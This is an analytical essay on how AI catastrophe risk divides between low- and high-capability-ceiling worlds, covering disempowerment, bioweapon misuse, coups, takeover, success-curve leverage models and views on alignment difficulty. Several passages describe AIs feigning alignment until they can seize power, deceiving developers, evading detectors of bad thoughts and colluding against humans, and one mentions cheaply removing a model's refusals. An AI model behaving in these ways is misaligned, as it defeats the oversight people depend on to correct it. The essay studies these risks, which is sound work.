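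Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy state to repair a broken economy, for example by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, shifts the burden to the state. Citizens would then depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on them for taxes.

In the milder outcome, people stay rich but lose their influence over what happens. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't meet their basic needs. For either to happen, AI only has to be better value than people at most jobs. Neither requires a sudden jump in capability, or even misaligned AI, since every system could be doing what its owner asked.

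*Why do we need social singularity? (2026)* criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. A low ceiling would interrupt it, but companies could keep installing AI for decades after its abilities stopped improving. The criticism therefore succeeds only if progress stops before AI can replace most workers.

### Easier access to weapons of mass destruction

Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, thinks people worry too much about whether AI will escape human control and too little about the power it will give to whoever uses it. He asks in *ASI existential risk* (2025) whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could end humanity or kill more than 90% of people. This is a stricter version of Nick Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis*, which also includes technologies that are expensive and difficult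 to make.

Nielsen's main example is a member of a doomsday cult who asks an AI to design a virus that combines the worst features of several known diseases, and help make it. A well-trained commercial model refuses. But armies and many open-source developers will want models without such restrictions, and removing them is cheap. The biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues spent a few hundred dollars retraining a publicly available model to be far more helpful with pandemic agents. Nielsen concludes that aligning individual systems can't prevent this kind of misuse for long, because someone will always have an unaligned one.

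Some people would ask an AI to help them cause a catastrophe. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists, and its leaders were trying to bring about the apocalypse. According to one historian, police found that the cult had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people, though its attacks killed dozens. Nielsen fears that AI will supply the competence such groups have lacked.

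This route fits a low-ceiling world least well of the four. Nielsen assumes that AI already outperforms people at virtually any cognitive task, and says that the virus example won't worry anyone who is pessimistic about AI's ceiling. But he also compares the AI to a team of brilliant scientific advisers, and AI at the level of the best experts could fill that role. A higher ceiling would probably bring dangerous discoveries sooner, including some that people would have needed centuries to make.

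Whether a recipe for ruin exists at all depends on how nature works, and there is little evidence about it. Nielsen thinks it likely, an acquaintance he greatly respects thinks it extremely unlikely, and he admits that neither can prove it. He cites fire as a counterexample to the common intuition that great destruction must be expensive. One person with no money can start a fire that causes billions of dollars of damage, and in 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection and still lost $55 billion to fires.

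### Forecasts of risk at a given capability

Researchers have studied how much the risk from biological weapons would rise if AI reached a particular level of ability. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3%, which rose to 1.5% if language models had several new capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. So the median expert expected a fivefold increase from AI that was no better than the best humans.

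*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* presents a separate model of lone attackers, based on historical cases and expert judgement. If AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan attacks, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1%. That would mean 12,000 more expected deaths per year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

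Later evidence has been slightly reassuring. The organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial of how much access to language models improved people's laboratory skills. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters lowered their estimates a little after seeing the results from mid-2025. They also said the risk of a large outbreak would be about twice as high if a future trial found a fivefold improvement in skill.

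If nothing else changed, a 1.5% annual risk would add up to about a 36% chance of at least one such epidemic in 30 years, compared with 9% at the baseline. But Covid-19 killed millions of people without threatening human survival, so a forecast about 100,000 deaths is weak evidence about extinction. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, in which both experts and skilled forecasters thought biological threats less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or human extinction. The epidemic forecasts are good evidence that expert-level AI makes mass casualties more likely, but they don't provide the conditional risk needed for the two-world example.

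### Would people have time to recover?

Someone who thinks that risk concentrates in high-ceiling worlds can accept all four routes and still argue that catastrophe is unlikely under a low ceiling. They could say that these disasters would be slower, more visible or easier to recover from, so people would usually stop them in time.

This reply is most convincing for weapons. An epidemic is hard to miss, and nearly all conceivable ones would leave billions of survivors. If dangerous designs arrived slowly, governments would have time to screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile vaccines, and AI would help the defenders too. Nielsen agrees that societies have mostly coped by fixing problems as they arose, though he doubts they can keep doing so. The reply fails if there is a recipe for ruin that expert-level AI could find, because its first use might leave no chance to fix the problem.

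A recent case in computer security shows this kind of repair under way. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies told the US government, withheld their methods and moved up their own switch to newer standards, which don't share the flaws, from several years away to the first half of 2027. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, and Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, also concludes that a collapse of cryptography isn't imminent.

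This is good evidence that AI can now find serious flaws in systems everyone relies on, a skill Karnofsky's hidden AIs would need. But it is poor evidence about extinction, because the discovery has so far been a warning rather than a disaster. Even if criminals had made it first, stealing secrets and money would not come close to killing everyone. A replacement was also ready. Biological weaknesses are harder to fix because nobody can upgrade the human immune system in a few months.

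The reply is about half right for a takeover by human-level AIs. AIs that are no cleverer than people would make mistakes, and some of their early attempts should fail visibly. Karnofsky expects scattered incidents of this kind but doubts they would be enough, because people in revolutions can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning. AIs could also still be copied quickly under a low ceiling. People could recover from a failed attempt, but probably not after the AIs had a secure base and better weapons than everyone else.

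Coups aren't slow either, and an AI's secret loyalty is invisible until someone uses it. Dictatorships have often ended when crowds filled the streets or soldiers changed sides, but an army of loyal machines would prevent both. A low ceiling would help in a different way, because other countries would probably have AI nearly as good as the dictator's. A coup in one country would then be less likely to turn into permanent rule over the whole world.

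The reply is weakest for gradual disempowerment, even though it is the slowest route and in some ways the easiest to observe, since anyone can look up the share of income that goes to wages. The people with most reason to object would be losing the economic and political power they would need to change it, and rapid growth could make the trend look like good news. Kulveit and colleagues call the eventual loss of power effectively irreversible and write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it. But they don't estimate how likely it is, and people would still control governments and armies in the early stages, when it would be easiest to change course.

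### What kind of plateau would keep humanity safe?

Three philosophers have worked out what it would take for a limit on AI to save humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from a two-step argument that AI will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, one of the steps must fail, and they describe four ways this could happen:

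- *Technical plateau:* scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau:* humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- *Alignment:* extremely powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity.
- *Oversight:* people reliably detect and disable any AI that would.

One argument for a technical plateau is that intelligence may be a bundle of separate skills, in which case "superintelligence" isn't a coherent concept. Bostrom answers that a mind that had ordinary human thoughts a trillion times faster would still be superintelligent. Cappelen and colleagues add that AI might improve itself, that millions of human-level AIs in charge of weapons and industry could be dangerous enough without being superintelligent, and that steady returns from extra computing power suggest such AI is coming. Sceptics answer that larger language models won't learn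 to plan, or that developers will run out of human-written data. Those obstacles might delay AI by decades, but Cappelen and colleagues are asking about the next few thousand years.

A cultural plateau is hard to achieve because people disagree about the danger, powerful AI is tempting to build, and anyone who stops alone falls behind rivals who don't. A frightening accident might change that, as Three Mile Island did for American nuclear power. So if safety researchers prevent an accident that would have led to a ban, AI companies may go on to build something that no safety measure can stop. Cappelen and colleagues suggest preparing to use accidents to win support for a ban, though they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen. They also point out that none of the historical bans and retreats they discuss has lasted anything like a thousand years.

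Their technical plateau is a much stricter condition than a low ceiling, because it excludes any AI powerful enough to destroy humanity, whether by its own choice or in the hands of terrorists. A world where AI levels off near the best experts but could still overwhelm humanity by numbers has a low ceiling but no technical plateau. So even if we were certain that AI would never be vastly superhuman, we couldn't conclude that humanity is safe.

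To estimate the probability of doom, Cappelen and colleagues treat the four stories as layers of protection and multiply the chances that each one fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each has a 50% chance of failing, the probability of doom is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If each has a 90% chance of failing, it is about 66%, and if each has a 10% chance, it is 0.01%. Small disagreements about each layer therefore become large disagreements about the total. They also calculate that if the two plateaus have an 80% chance of preventing doom, alignment and oversight together must have at least a 75% chance of preventing it in the remaining cases to keep the total below 5%. These numbers are only examples, but the calculation shows how much confidence in the layers a low estimate requires.

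### How the 89% share changes

The same method applies to the 3% figure. Suppose half of low-ceiling worlds have a true technical plateau and are safe. In the other half, humanity still has three layers of protection: a ban, alignment and oversight. If each fails with probability f, the risk in a low-ceiling world is ½ × f³. For the risk to be 3%, each layer must fail only about 39% of the time. If each fails two-thirds of the time, the risk is 15%.

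The table shows how much of the total risk then lies in high-ceiling worlds, keeping the conditional risk there at 95%.

| Chance that each layer fails | Risk in a low-ceiling world | High-ceiling share at 20% credence | At 10% credence | At 1% credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 3% | 89% | 78% | 24% |
| 50% | 6.25% | 79% | 63% | 13% |
| 67% | 15% | 61% | 41% | 6% |

With 20% credence in the high-ceiling world, raising the risk in the low-ceiling world to 15% increases that world's contribution from 2.4 percentage points to 12. The high-ceiling world still contributes 19 points, so its share of the total risk is 19/31, or about 61%.

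Nobody has measured whether 3% or 15% is closer to the truth, and the choice depends partly on what counts as a catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to direct their own lives, but not a world in which AI merely holds political power. A planner who also counts permanent dictatorship or political irrelevance should use a higher number, because those are among the outcomes human-level AI could most easily cause.

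At 15%, high-ceiling worlds hold most of the risk only if a planner's credence in them is above about 14%, compared with about 3% before. A planner with a 10% credence would now find most of the risk in low-ceiling worlds.

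## How does leverage change the answer?

Nordhaus's objection to the dismal theorem also applies to these shares of risk, because they don't measure how far extra work would lower the probability of catastrophe.

Suppose one research programme would cut the risk in the high-ceiling world from 95% to 94.9%, and another with the same budget would cut the risk in the low-ceiling world from 3% to 2%. If a planner thinks there is a 20% chance that the ceiling is high, the first programme removes 0.02 percentage points of total risk and the second removes 0.8 points, 40 times as much, even though the high-ceiling world holds 89% of the risk. The planner therefore needs to estimate how far effort can reduce the risk in each world, as well as how large that risk is.

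### The logistic success curve

The common model for this goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 fictional dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. In it, Amber has invested in a company building drones to buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets. The project's head, Mr Topaz, has hardly considered that someone might trick the drones into giving money away. Amber asks Coral, a security expert, to give him some tips, and argues that raising the project's chance of being secure from 0% to 10% would be very valuable.

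Coral replies that effort multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points. If the odds against Topaz are 1,000,000 to 1, tactful advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, which would raise his chance of success by 0.0004 percentage points. Coral would rather help a project that already had a 15% chance. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise that project's chance to about 47%, a gain of 32 percentage points, which is about 80,000 times Topaz's gain.

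The *logistic success curve* expresses this as a formula. If S is the probability of success, and effort and difficulty are in the same units, then

S = 1 / (1 + e^−(effort − difficulty))

Each additional unit of effort multiplies the odds of success, S/(1 − S), by e, or about 2.7. If effort is five units short of the difficulty, one more unit raises the chance of success from 0.7% to 1.8%. If effort equals the difficulty, one more unit raises the chance from 50% to 73%. If effort is already four units above the difficulty, one more unit raises it only from 98.2% to 99.3%.

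The slope of the curve gives the effect of a small amount of extra effort. Writing x for effort minus difficulty and differentiating gives

dS/dx = e^−x / (1 + e^−x)²

The slope of S = 1/(1 + e^−x) with respect to x is e^−x/(1 + e^−x)², which equals S(1 − S) because 1 − S is e^−x/(1 + e^−x). The slope peaks at 0.25 when S is 50%, and falls to 0.0475 when S is 5% or 95% and to about 0.01 when S is 1% or 99%. The inverse of the formula for S converts a probability into log-odds. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) recommends log-odds for extinction risk because they stretch out the probabilities near zero and one.

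### Shlegeris's 50% rule

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris draws a practical rule from the curve. A project that helps in worlds where doom is 50% likely should usually beat one that helps where doom is 1% or 99% likely. So people who put the probability of doom below 50% should target worlds worse than they expect, and people who put it above 50% should target worlds better than they expect. Shlegeris thinks this is basically why many prominent alignment researchers, who put doom well below 50%, often work on surprisingly bad scenarios. He says people who work on catastrophic biological risks commonly reason this way too.

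The rule is about what to work on and has no bearing on what to believe. Someone who studies a very bad scenario because of the rule can agree with a critic that the scenario is unlikely and still argue that working on it does the most good.

The rule doesn't specify how far from their best guess a planner should aim. The worlds where the curve is steepest may also be improbable, so the planner has to weight the slope by each world's probability. Suppose a planner's best guess about the difficulty implies an 88% chance of survival, and their uncertainty about it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of two units. The slope is greatest in worlds where survival is 50% likely, but those worlds are less probable than the best guess. Slope times probability is highest where survival is about 66% likely, so this planner should aim at worlds moderately worse than expected.

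### One formula for both arguments

To compare whole worlds, a planner can multiply each world's slope by its credence, c:

leverage in world i = cᵢ × Sᵢ × (1 − Sᵢ)

If success means avoiding catastrophe, 1 − S is the conditional risk, and c × (1 − S) is the world's contribution to total risk. The risk-concentration argument is based on this quantity, and the leverage argument is based on the same quantity multiplied by S, the chance of survival. If survival is fairly likely in every world, S is similar everywhere and leverage is greatest where the risk is greatest. If survival is very unlikely in the riskiest worlds, multiplying by S can more than cancel their larger share of the risk. People who accept this model therefore disagree only about its inputs, above all the chance of survival under a high ceiling.

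With the survival chances from the two-world example, 5% under a high ceiling and 97% under a low one, the leverage is:

- High ceiling: 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0095
- Low ceiling: 0.8 × 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.0233

The high-ceiling world holds 89% of the risk but only 29% of the leverage. It has about eight times as much risk as the low-ceiling world, but survival there is about 19 times less likely. If the chance of survival under a high ceiling were 40%, its leverage would be 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.048, or 67% of the total.

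| Chance of survival under a high ceiling | High-ceiling share of risk | High-ceiling share of leverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 8% |
| 5% | 89% | 29% |
| 13.4% | 88% | 50% |
| 40% | 83% | 67% |
| 50% | 81% | 68% |
| 90% | 45% | 44% |

As the chance of surviving a high-ceiling world rises from 1% to 50%, that world's share of the risk hardly changes, but its share of the leverage rises from 8% to 68%. The high-ceiling world has more leverage than the low-ceiling one when its chance of survival is between about 13% and 87%. Above that range, it is safe enough to need little extra help. Two planners could agree that a high ceiling would probably be fatal and still target different worlds, because one puts survival at 5% and the other at 40%.

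Shlegeris's rule would mislead the planner with the 5% estimate. This planner's overall probability of doom is 21.4%, so under the rule they would target worlds worse than they expect. The only such world in the example is the high-ceiling one, which is so much worse that it lies beyond the steep part of the curve. The rule works better when there are many worlds of intermediate difficulty to choose from.

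The result is even more sensitive to the risk in the low-ceiling world. If that risk is 15%, as it could be if bans, alignment and oversight often fail, the low-ceiling world's leverage rises to 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.102. The high-ceiling world's leverage can't exceed 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, so once the low-ceiling risk passes about 7%, the low-ceiling world has more leverage whatever the high-ceiling world's chance of survival. With a low-ceiling risk of 15%, the high-ceiling world in the original example would still hold 61% of the risk but only 9% of the leverage.

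*Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* argues the opposite, that it makes little difference where the probability of doom lies between 1% and 99%. Even 1% would make AI the most important existential risk, it argues, and people probably need to try as many projects as possible anyway. This is reasonable for someone deciding whether to work on AI or nuclear war, but much less convincing for someone deciding which kind of AI world to target, because the slope is 25 times greater when doom is 50% likely than when it is 99% likely.

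### Affectable worlds

The essay *Different Senses of Alignment by Default* applies the same reasoning to the difficulty of alignment. It uses the term *affectable worlds* for worlds where human choices most affect outcomes, and it describes five grades of difficulty.

| Grade | What it would take to avoid catastrophic misalignment |
|---|---|
| Strong alignment by default | Nothing, because advanced intelligence brings good goals with it |
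| Semi-weak alignment by default | Ordinary market incentives |
| Weak alignment by default | Market incentives plus normal safety concern, social norms and the usual policy responses |
| Tractable alignment | Special but feasible effort in research, policy and AI companies |
| Intractable alignment | Radical limits on AI development |

In the three easiest grades, extra effort adds little because humanity would probably succeed without it. In the hardest, alignment research adds little because the problem is too difficult. The essay therefore concentrates on tractable alignment, and gives a formula for comparing the grades:

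Expected value of an intervention = P(world) × value of the intervention in that world × its tractability in that world

P(world) is the credence, and tractability corresponds to the slope of the curve. "Value" has to mean what success would be worth, or the formula would count the chance of success twice. The writer's credence in tractable alignment is a bit below 50%, but he or she argues that this grade may still dominate the calculation.

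That conclusion follows partly from the definitions. The essay describes tractable worlds as those where special effort is both necessary and sufficient, so effort is bound to have a large effect in them. It is harder to estimate how probable such worlds are and how much a given project would change them, and the essay gives no numbers for a project's effect. Leverage depends on the action as well as the world. If alignment is intractable, limiting AI development might still save humanity, though according to the essay, coordination and enforcement problems would make this hard.

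The five grades don't correspond to ceiling height, but they show a weakness in the two-world calculation, which assigns each world a single probability of survival. Suppose 35% of high-ceiling worlds are safe whatever anyone does, 55% are lost whatever anyone does, and 10% could go either way, with a 50% chance of survival. Overall survival under a high ceiling is still 40%, but the average slope is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 instead of 0.24. High-ceiling worlds' share of the leverage falls from 67% to 18%.

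The low-ceiling world's leverage could shrink for the same reason, so the 18% is no more reliable than the 67%. A planner needs to know how often the outcome is close, which an average chance of survival doesn't show. In *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024), finm argues that the more uncertain people are about how much effort a problem requires, the less they should expect their own effort to make the difference.

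### Does effort go equally far in both worlds?

The calculation also assumes that a unit of effort multiplies the odds of survival by the same amount under either ceiling, but there is no particular reason why it should. If effort moves the high-ceiling world k times as far along its curve as it moves the low-ceiling world, the high-ceiling leverage must be multiplied by k.

| Effect of effort under a high ceiling, relative to a low one (k) | High-ceiling share of leverage at 5% survival | At 40% survival |
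|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 4% | 17% |
| Half | 17% | 51% |
| Equal | 29% | 67% |
| Twice | 45% | 80% |
| Ten times | 80% | 95% |

At 5% survival, the high-ceiling world becomes the better target if effort goes about 2.5 times as far there. At 40% survival, it stops being the better target if effort goes less than about half as far. Differences of that size are easy to imagine. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* defines tractability as the fraction of a problem that doubling resources would be expected to solve, and estimates that it varies by two to three orders of magnitude among problems people spend time analysing. The essay presents this range as fairly narrow, but it is much wider than a factor of 2.5. The comparison is only rough, because the range covers unrelated problems, whereas AI safety under a high ceiling and under a low one have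 a lot in common.

We might expect k to be below one because researchers can test their methods on AI systems that resemble those of a low-ceiling world, while nobody can yet test anything on an AI vastly more capable than humanity. But k could also be above one, because companies would fix many low-ceiling problems for commercial reasons, as Wentworth argued, so extra work on those problems might change little.

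Shlegeris also points out that work on hard cases may carry over to easy ones. Cryptographers assume that someone is reading every message, even though this is usually false, because a method that works under that assumption will also work when nobody is reading, while a method designed for when nobody is reading may not work when someone is. If a safety method designed for a high ceiling helped equally under both ceilings, its total leverage at 5% survival would be 0.0095 + 0.0233 = 0.0328, compared with 0.0233 for a method that helped only under a low ceiling. So the best project could be one designed for high-ceiling worlds even if low-ceiling worlds hold most of the leverage, provided that it does carry over and requires no more resources.

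### Is the curve logistic at all?

There have been no AI catastrophes, so nobody has fitted a success curve to data on them. People use the logistic curve mainly because it is simple. *Logistic regression is not fucked* explains that the curve assumes success depends on whether a hidden quantity passes a fixed threshold, and that this quantity follows a particular bell-shaped distribution. According to the piece, there is no clear theoretical reason to prefer this distribution to the normal distribution, the usual bell curve, and the choice rarely matters in practice.

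The choice of distribution matters only a little here. Replacing the logistic distribution with a normal one lowers the high-ceiling share of the leverage at 5% survival from 29% to 27% and moves the crossover from about 13% survival to about 19%. The answer changes only for a planner whose survival estimate is between about 13% and 19%.

Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a more radically different curve in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). He considers one-off problems, such as answering a research question, that people solve completely once they have spent some amount D and not at all before then. They may not know D even to the nearest factor of ten. As a rough approximation, he treats each doubling of resources between a lowest plausible value, x, and a highest, y, as equally likely to bring success. The chance of success by the time spending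 reaches z is then

ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

and the next unit of spending adds 1/(z × ln(y/x)) to it.

Suppose D lies somewhere between 1 and 10,000 units. After 10 units of spending, the chance of success is 25%, and the next unit adds about 1.1 percentage points. After 100 units, the chance is 50%, but the next unit adds only 0.11 points. Extra effort is therefore ten times less effective at 50% than at 25% on Cotton-Barratt's curve, whereas on the logistic curve it is a third more effective. On Cotton-Barratt's model, extra money helps most where people have spent least, rather than where the odds are even. This would favour high-ceiling worlds if researchers have neglected them.

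The two models conflict less if each unit of effort on the logistic curve stands for a doubling of resources. A doubling then helps most when the odds are even, but it costs far more when spending is already high. To estimate what an extra million dollars would do, a planner therefore needs to know how much people have already spent on each kind of world.

Cotton-Barratt's model assumes that the problem has a solution. When a commenter raised this, he answered that if a solution exists with probability p, work on the problem is worth exactly p times what it would be worth if a solution were certain. Someone who thinks there is only a 10% chance that anyone could ever control a vastly superhuman AI would therefore divide the value of trying by ten. A planner could still find the work worthwhile if very few people were doing it.

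Very low estimates of success may also be wrong. A commenter on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* asked whether Coral could make a million predictions as confident as the one about Topaz and be wrong only once. Suppose there is a 2% chance that Coral has misjudged Topaz, and that if she has, his real chance of success is 15%. The average slope is then about 0.02 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.0026, roughly 2,500 times what Coral's own odds imply, so nearly all the value of helping Topaz comes from the possibility that Coral is wrong about him. Anyone who puts survival under a high ceiling at one in a million should do the same check before giving up on it.

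### Is survival all that counts?

The model sorts every outcome into success or failure, so it treats all surviving worlds as equally good. If survival under a high ceiling would lead to a much better future, leverage there should count for more. At 5% survival, a future about 2.5 times as valuable would make the two worlds equal. If the future were vastly more valuable than that, the planner would again need an answer to Pascal's mugging. Someone who mainly cares whether people alive today survive may see little difference in value between the two worlds.

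The model also assigns no value to improving a world that would have survived anyway. *Different Senses of Alignment by Default* notes that even if AI turned out to be aligned without special effort, people could still affect how fast it develops, who benefits from it and how much harm its misuse causes.

Catastrophes also differ in severity. Low-ceiling catastrophes might more often be permanent dictatorships, and high-ceiling ones might more often be extinction. If a planner considered the average low-ceiling catastrophe half as bad as the average high-ceiling one, the high-ceiling share of the leverage at 5% survival would rise from 29% to 45%.

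## Are high-ceiling worlds unwinnable?

In the two-world example, the high-ceiling world is a poor target if humanity has a 5% chance of surviving it and a good one if the chance is 40%. Supporters of the leverage argument therefore need to show that survival there is very unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky has made the best-known case for this.

### One critical try

Yudkowsky thinks that aligning a superintelligence is possible in principle. He wrote in 2022 that people could probably do it in six months if they had a textbook from the next century listing the simple methods that work. But we don't have that textbook, and he worries that the first serious mistake will be fatal. Developers can learn from failures with an AI too weak to kill everyone, but if they fail with one that is strong enough, nobody will be left to try again.

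Engineers sometimes get things right the first time, so Yudkowsky also argues that lessons from weaker AIs won't carry over to stronger ones. Some problems appear only at high capability. Studying an AI that can't yet deceive its developers reveals little about how it will behave once it can. If deception appears about midway through the sequence of problems, roughly half of them will first show up after AIs have started hiding things. Training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts partly teaches it to have bad thoughts the detector misses.

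People also can't vet a plan that relies on facts they don't know. Yudkowsky compares this to giving someone in the thirteenth century the full design of an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold. He doesn't expect rival superintelligences to keep each other in check either, because they could make a deal that leaves humans out.

He also doesn't think developers can stop at a weak, safe AI. He guessed that two years after the first developer became able to destroy the world, five more would be too. The first would therefore have to use its AI to do something drastic enough to stop the others, and an AI that could do that would already be dangerous.

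Yudkowsky and Soares return to the problem of the single try in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book. "Before" is the period when AI can't kill everyone, and "After" is when it can. Developers have to do all their testing Before, but their methods have to work After. Suppose you tested whether your colleague Bob would make a good dictator of your country by making him pretend dictator of your town. He might behave well only because the townspeople could still beat him up. Developers could try to fool an AI into believing it could take over, but an AI that falls for this is probably not the one they need to worry about.

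The usual reply is that AI will cross this gap in many small steps. In an exchange under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an alignment researcher pointed out that there would be many generations of Bobs, and that one might be mayor of a town and a later one governor of a province before any of them ran the world. All of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while making mistakes at other tasks. The researcher thought it much more likely that people would see increasingly large failures, and that if humanity lost, it would be after missing many chances.

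Others answered that however small the steps are, one of them is the first at which an AI could take over. An AI that wanted to do so would have a reason to behave well until then, and developers couldn't test beforehand whether their monitoring would catch an attempt. Another commenter said that people already see failures growing and respond with one-off patches that don't fix the underlying problem.

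Both sides make a valid point, but neither point establishes how likely alignment is to fail at the last step. As another participant remarked, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The one-try argument shows that developers can't be sure their methods will work at that step. That is a strong reason not to be confident of survival, but it is consistent with either a 20% or a 0.1% chance.

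To get to something like 0.1%, Yudkowsky also needs the claim that an AI's abilities will carry over to new conditions much better than its good behaviour. His main evidence is human evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants and produced a species that invented contraception. That is only one case, and AI developers, unlike evolution, can to some extent inspect an AI's motives and correct them along the way.

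### How hard is the problem?

Lawfare's review of the book lists three questions the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists.

In 2023, Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a scale of how hard alignment could be, running from trivial, through building a steam engine, the Apollo programme and solving P versus NP, to impossible. P versus NP is the unsolved question of whether every problem whose solution is easy to check is also easy to solve. Recent AI results in mathematics make "as hard as P versus NP" sound a little less hopeless than it did in 2023.

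Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, thinks the difficulty of alignment could well be at the Apollo level. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025), he describes current models as pretty well aligned, and expects developers to cope if they only have to train away bad behaviour that is easy to detect. But he argues that developers have so far faced only the easy version of the problem, in which a person can read what a model did and see whether it was bad.

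Hubinger worries most about training AI on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. Money and influence help with almost any goal, so this training could produce an AI that seeks power and pretends to be aligned until it has enough. In early 2024 he put the chance that this would be a catastrophic problem at 20–25%. He put it at 10–15% for training that accidentally brings out a misaligned personality, and at 5–10% for misalignment from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. By late 2025 he had lowered the last figure to 1–5%. Even the upper ends of his three original ranges add up to only 50%, so someone can think alignment is very hard without thinking it is hopeless.

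*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023) turns Olah's scale into ten levels, according to which technique would be enough:

- **Levels 1 to 3:** AI is aligned by default, or becomes aligned through training on feedback from people or from other AIs.
- **Levels 4 to 6:** People need AI's help to supervise AI, and eventually tools that can read its internal workings.
- **Level 7:** Researchers have to experiment on dangerous systems while they can still contain them.
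- **Levels 8 to 10:** Experiments are useless or too dangerous, so safety depends on theory worked out in advance (8) or a replacement for today's kind of AI (9), or is impossible (10).

Martin puts a *sharp left turn* between levels 7 and 8. This is a sudden gain in understanding that lets AI evade every existing method. Yudkowsky's argument describes a world at level 8 or above. Martin thinks the right strategy depends on the level. If alignment is easy, people should worry more about misuse and economic disruption. If it is extremely hard, they should try to demonstrate that and build support for stopping.

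*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* (Dickens, 2026) argues that AI could kill us even if alignment is easy. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769, seventy-one years after Thomas Savery patented a steam pump. No earlier steam device had needed brakes, so Cugnot left them out, and he allegedly drove into a wall. Dickens imagines an AI company that aligns one model, scales up to superintelligence, and misses a flaw that it could have fixed with a little tinkering. Or the company might know how to align its AI but skip the work because a rival is close behind. Dickens puts the chance of extinction from misalignment at about 10% even if alignment is easy and the methods carry over to superintelligence.

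Several commenters replied that if the methods don't carry over, the problem was never as easy as Olah's steam engine. Another commenter read the scale as a measure of total work. Very loose estimates, made with the help of language models, are that making steam engines safe took perhaps 15,000–30,000 person-years, the rocketry that led to the Moon landings took about 3.5 million, and AI safety has had between 3,600 and 27,000 so far. If alignment is an Apollo-sized problem, then whether it is winnable depends on how quickly that much work can be done.

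The commenters are right about the flaw that doesn't carry over, but their objection doesn't rule out Dickens's second scenario. That scenario is a reason for fear but not for giving up, because if an easy problem is fatal only because companies rush, people could change the outcome by making companies more careful.

Karnofsky has argued that human-level AIs could defeat humanity through sheer numbers, but he doesn't think we are bound to lose. In early 2023 he put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even if the safety field stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. He thought it plausible that human-level AI would be cheap and easy to align. A model trained mostly on human writing already has the concept of doing what its supervisor hopes for, and an AI no cleverer than its auditors might struggle to fool them consistently. Aligned AIs could then outnumber misaligned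 ones and help people look for a lasting solution. They might also produce a demonstration that convinces governments of the danger, or make computer systems secure enough to contain much stronger AI.

Karnofsky calls his picture vague and says people could easily name ways it might fail. He argues the burden of proof is on anyone who is nearly certain of takeover, which seems fair. But he warned that models would become more dangerous if companies relied more on reinforcement learning, which rewards an AI for results, and companies have since increased their reliance on it.

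Some researchers have still become more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the risk of extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no more progress on alignment. Someone with that estimate can't put more than 8% on worlds where extinction is practically certain. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try to reduce it, and has written that international coordination and large investments in safety could lower the risk from misalignment to 7%. He also expects many current methods to break down once models are far above human level, so his optimism depends on what people do before then.

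### The period before superintelligence

Even in a high-ceiling world, AI has to pass through a period in which it is roughly as good as the best human researchers. During that period, its overseers could still follow much of what it did, and a misaligned AI might not yet be able to win. AI could also do a large share of the alignment research.

Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, bases his strategy on this period. In *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), he argues that researchers don't have to align a superintelligence directly if they have an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it. If humans could have worked out how to align a superintelligence, this AI could too. Alignment research is also the field in which Leike's team is best placed to check the AI's work.

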